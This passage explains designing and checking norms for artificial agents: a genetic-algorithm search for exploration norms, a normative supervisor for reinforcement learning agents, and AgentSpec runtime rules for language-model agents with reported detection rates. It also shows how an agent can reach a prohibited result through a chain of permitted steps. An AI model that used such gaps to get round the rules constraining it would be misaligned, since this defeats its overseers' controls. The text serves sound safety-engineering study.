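In *Offline Evolution of Normative Systems* (2015), Hjelmblom tried this with a search that samples the possible sets instead of testing all of them. Three agents start on the same corner square of a grid and have to visit as many squares as they can. Each can see which neighbouring squares are unvisited and where other agents are, up to two squares away. Each agent prefers an unvisited square to a visited one and any move to staying put, and it breaks ties at random.

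The norms use the same protected blocks as the waste collectors' rules. Each has an overlap as its ground and restricts one overlap that could follow it. There are 24 such pairs, and for each the designer can choose one of the nine usable prohibitions, including no prohibition at all. (Hjelmblom allows diagonal moves in the description of the agents, but the list of overlaps that can follow one another fits only moves in four directions.)

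With nine choices for each of 24 norms, there are $9^{24}$, or about $8 \times 10^{22}$, possible sets of norms. Hjelmblom searched them with a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and produces the next generation by combining and randomly altering the better ones. The population had 100 candidates, half of them random and half with no prohibitions, and the search ran for 100 generations.

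Each candidate governed one run on each of three grids with 48, 49 and 50 squares. A run lasted as many moves as there were unvisited squares at the start, and its score was the share of those squares that the agents reached. A candidate that ever left an agent with no permissible act scored zero.

The search took five to six hours on a laptop. The best score rose from about 0.78, the score of agents without norms, to just above 0.86, with no clear improvement after generation 25. Hjelmblom puts the gain at roughly three more squares per run, although 0.08 of 48 squares is closer to four.

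Some of that gain is luck. Ties are broken at random, so the same norms score differently from run to run, and the best of thousands of scores will tend to be a lucky one. Separate test runs of a simplified set of norms are better evidence. They showed an average gain of two to three squares, but Hjelmblom does not report how many runs there were or how much their results varied.

#### What the search found

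One of the two highest scores came from a set of eight norms:

| Squares shared now | What the norm prohibits | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | "share nine" stays false | none |
| 6 | "share nine" becomes true or becomes false | no moving onto another agent's square |
| 4 | "share four" stays true or stays false | no staying put |
| 3 | "share six" becomes false | none |
| 2 | "share four" becomes true or becomes false | no going from two shared squares to four |
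| 2 | "share three" stays true | none |
| 0 | "share two" stays true | none |
| 0 | "share one" becomes true | no going from no shared squares to one |

Half of them do nothing. For example, if two blocks share three squares, "share six" is already false and cannot become false.

The norm against staying put has no benefit and can do harm. These agents stay put only when no other act is permissible, so banning it can change what an agent does only by leaving it with no permissible act. The norm survived because this never happened in the runs used to score it.

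Hjelmblom found that, of the 14 candidates that scored above 0.85, 13 prohibited moving onto another agent's square and 11 prohibited going from two shared squares to four. Hjelmblom kept only these two rules, which form the simplified set that gained two to three squares in the test runs.

The search also spent much of its effort on norms that look different but have the same effect. All that matters is which overlaps an agent may move to from each present overlap. Leaving out sets that permit nothing from some overlap, there are

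$$15 \times 7 \times 31 \times 15 \times 7 \times 15 \times 3 \approx 15 \text{ million}$$

different possibilities, where each factor counts the ways to permit at least one of the overlaps that can come next. The laptop took about two seconds per candidate. It could have scored all 15 million once in about a year, and a hundred laptops could have done so in four days. With the original coding, trying everything would have taken about five thousand million million years.

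#### What the score leaves out

The score counts only visited squares. A collision only wastes a move, so the rule against entering an occupied square survived because it helps exploration, not because it protects the robots. A rule that protected something else, such as a nesting bird on one of the squares, would lower the score, and the search would tend to remove it. A designer should therefore fix the protective norms in advance and let the search vary only the others.

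The score also does not penalise long lists of norms, or contradictory norms as long as the agents can still move. Hjelmblom suggests a penalty for length, since a few rules of thumb take less work to check.

Agents without norms are also an easy baseline to beat. Hjelmblom notes that it would be easy to plan a route on the seven-by-seven grid that visits all 48 remaining squares in 48 moves. The plan would need recalculating whenever the grid changed, whereas the norms would still apply. It is unclear whether they would still help, because the search used only three similar grids, three agents and one utility function. Hjelmblom leaves tests in other settings and comparisons with norms written by hand for later work.

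The search takes place before the agents start work. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), the agents carry out the search themselves as they interact. They give reasons for breaking norms, consider one another's reasons when deciding on sanctions, and use a genetic algorithm to produce new norms.

### Agents that learn

In all these programs, somebody wrote the utility function. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each act. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervisor, a separate program placed between such an agent and its environment. The supervisor turns the present state into a list of facts, uses a theorem prover to derive which acts comply with the norms, and lets the agent choose among those. If no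 act complies, it looks for the least serious violation. This is nearly the choice rule of a DALMAS, but the agent learns its ranking of the acts.

One test used a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts. The owner can change the norms without retraining the player. But a player that learned without the norms has no reason to avoid positions where its only useful acts are prohibited, and a filter that checks one step ahead may detect them too late.

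A later paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) by Neufeld and colleagues, makes norms part of the learning by treating each one as a separate objective, so that the agent learns to plan around violations. The method is a version of the penalty design that calculates the weights of the norms, which designers previously had to find by trial and error. It also allows some norms to take priority over others.

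If-then rules can also govern agents built on language models. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, such as the agent being about to run a command, a condition to test, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The trigger and condition work like a ground. The response differs from a deontic position because it specifies what the software does to the agent, not what the agent may bring about.

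Handwritten rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. Checking the rules took milliseconds. The results were weaker when a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the rules. For the household robots, about 96% of what its rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Its rules for coding agents identified 87% of the risky code, and its rules for self-driving cars prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios.

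Given the household figures, a rule's condition deserves as much attention as its prohibition. If the condition misses 29% of the hazards, the rule gives no protection in those cases, however strictly the software enforces it. Small error rates also add up over many acts.

### Checking an implementation

Four checks would catch most of the faults in these programs.

1. **Can the program compute every ground?** The exploring agents pass, because two blocks overlap only if the agents are within two squares of each other, which is exactly as far as they can see. A forest robot has to judge damage and diameter from its sensors, so its designer should measure how often it is wrong, and count missed cases separately from false alarms.

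2. **Does every agent always have a permissible act?** In a small system such as Rooms, a program can go through every situation. In a larger one, it can at least record each time the permissible set is empty over many runs. A clean record is weaker evidence than a complete check, as the norm against staying put shows. The designer may accept an empty set in a position that no run can reach, but should then make sure that every run starts properly.

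3. **Does every prohibition remove an act?** For each one, the program can look for a situation in which deleting it would enlarge the permissible set. If there is none, either the norm is redundant or someone has translated it wrongly, as with the damaged tree.

4. **Can an agent reach a prohibited result by a longer route?** A program can search for sequences of permitted acts that lead there. Hjelmblom's second rule stops an exploring agent from going directly from two shared squares to four, but the agent can go from two to three, then to six, then to four. As with the waste collectors' detour, whether that matters depends on what the rule is for.
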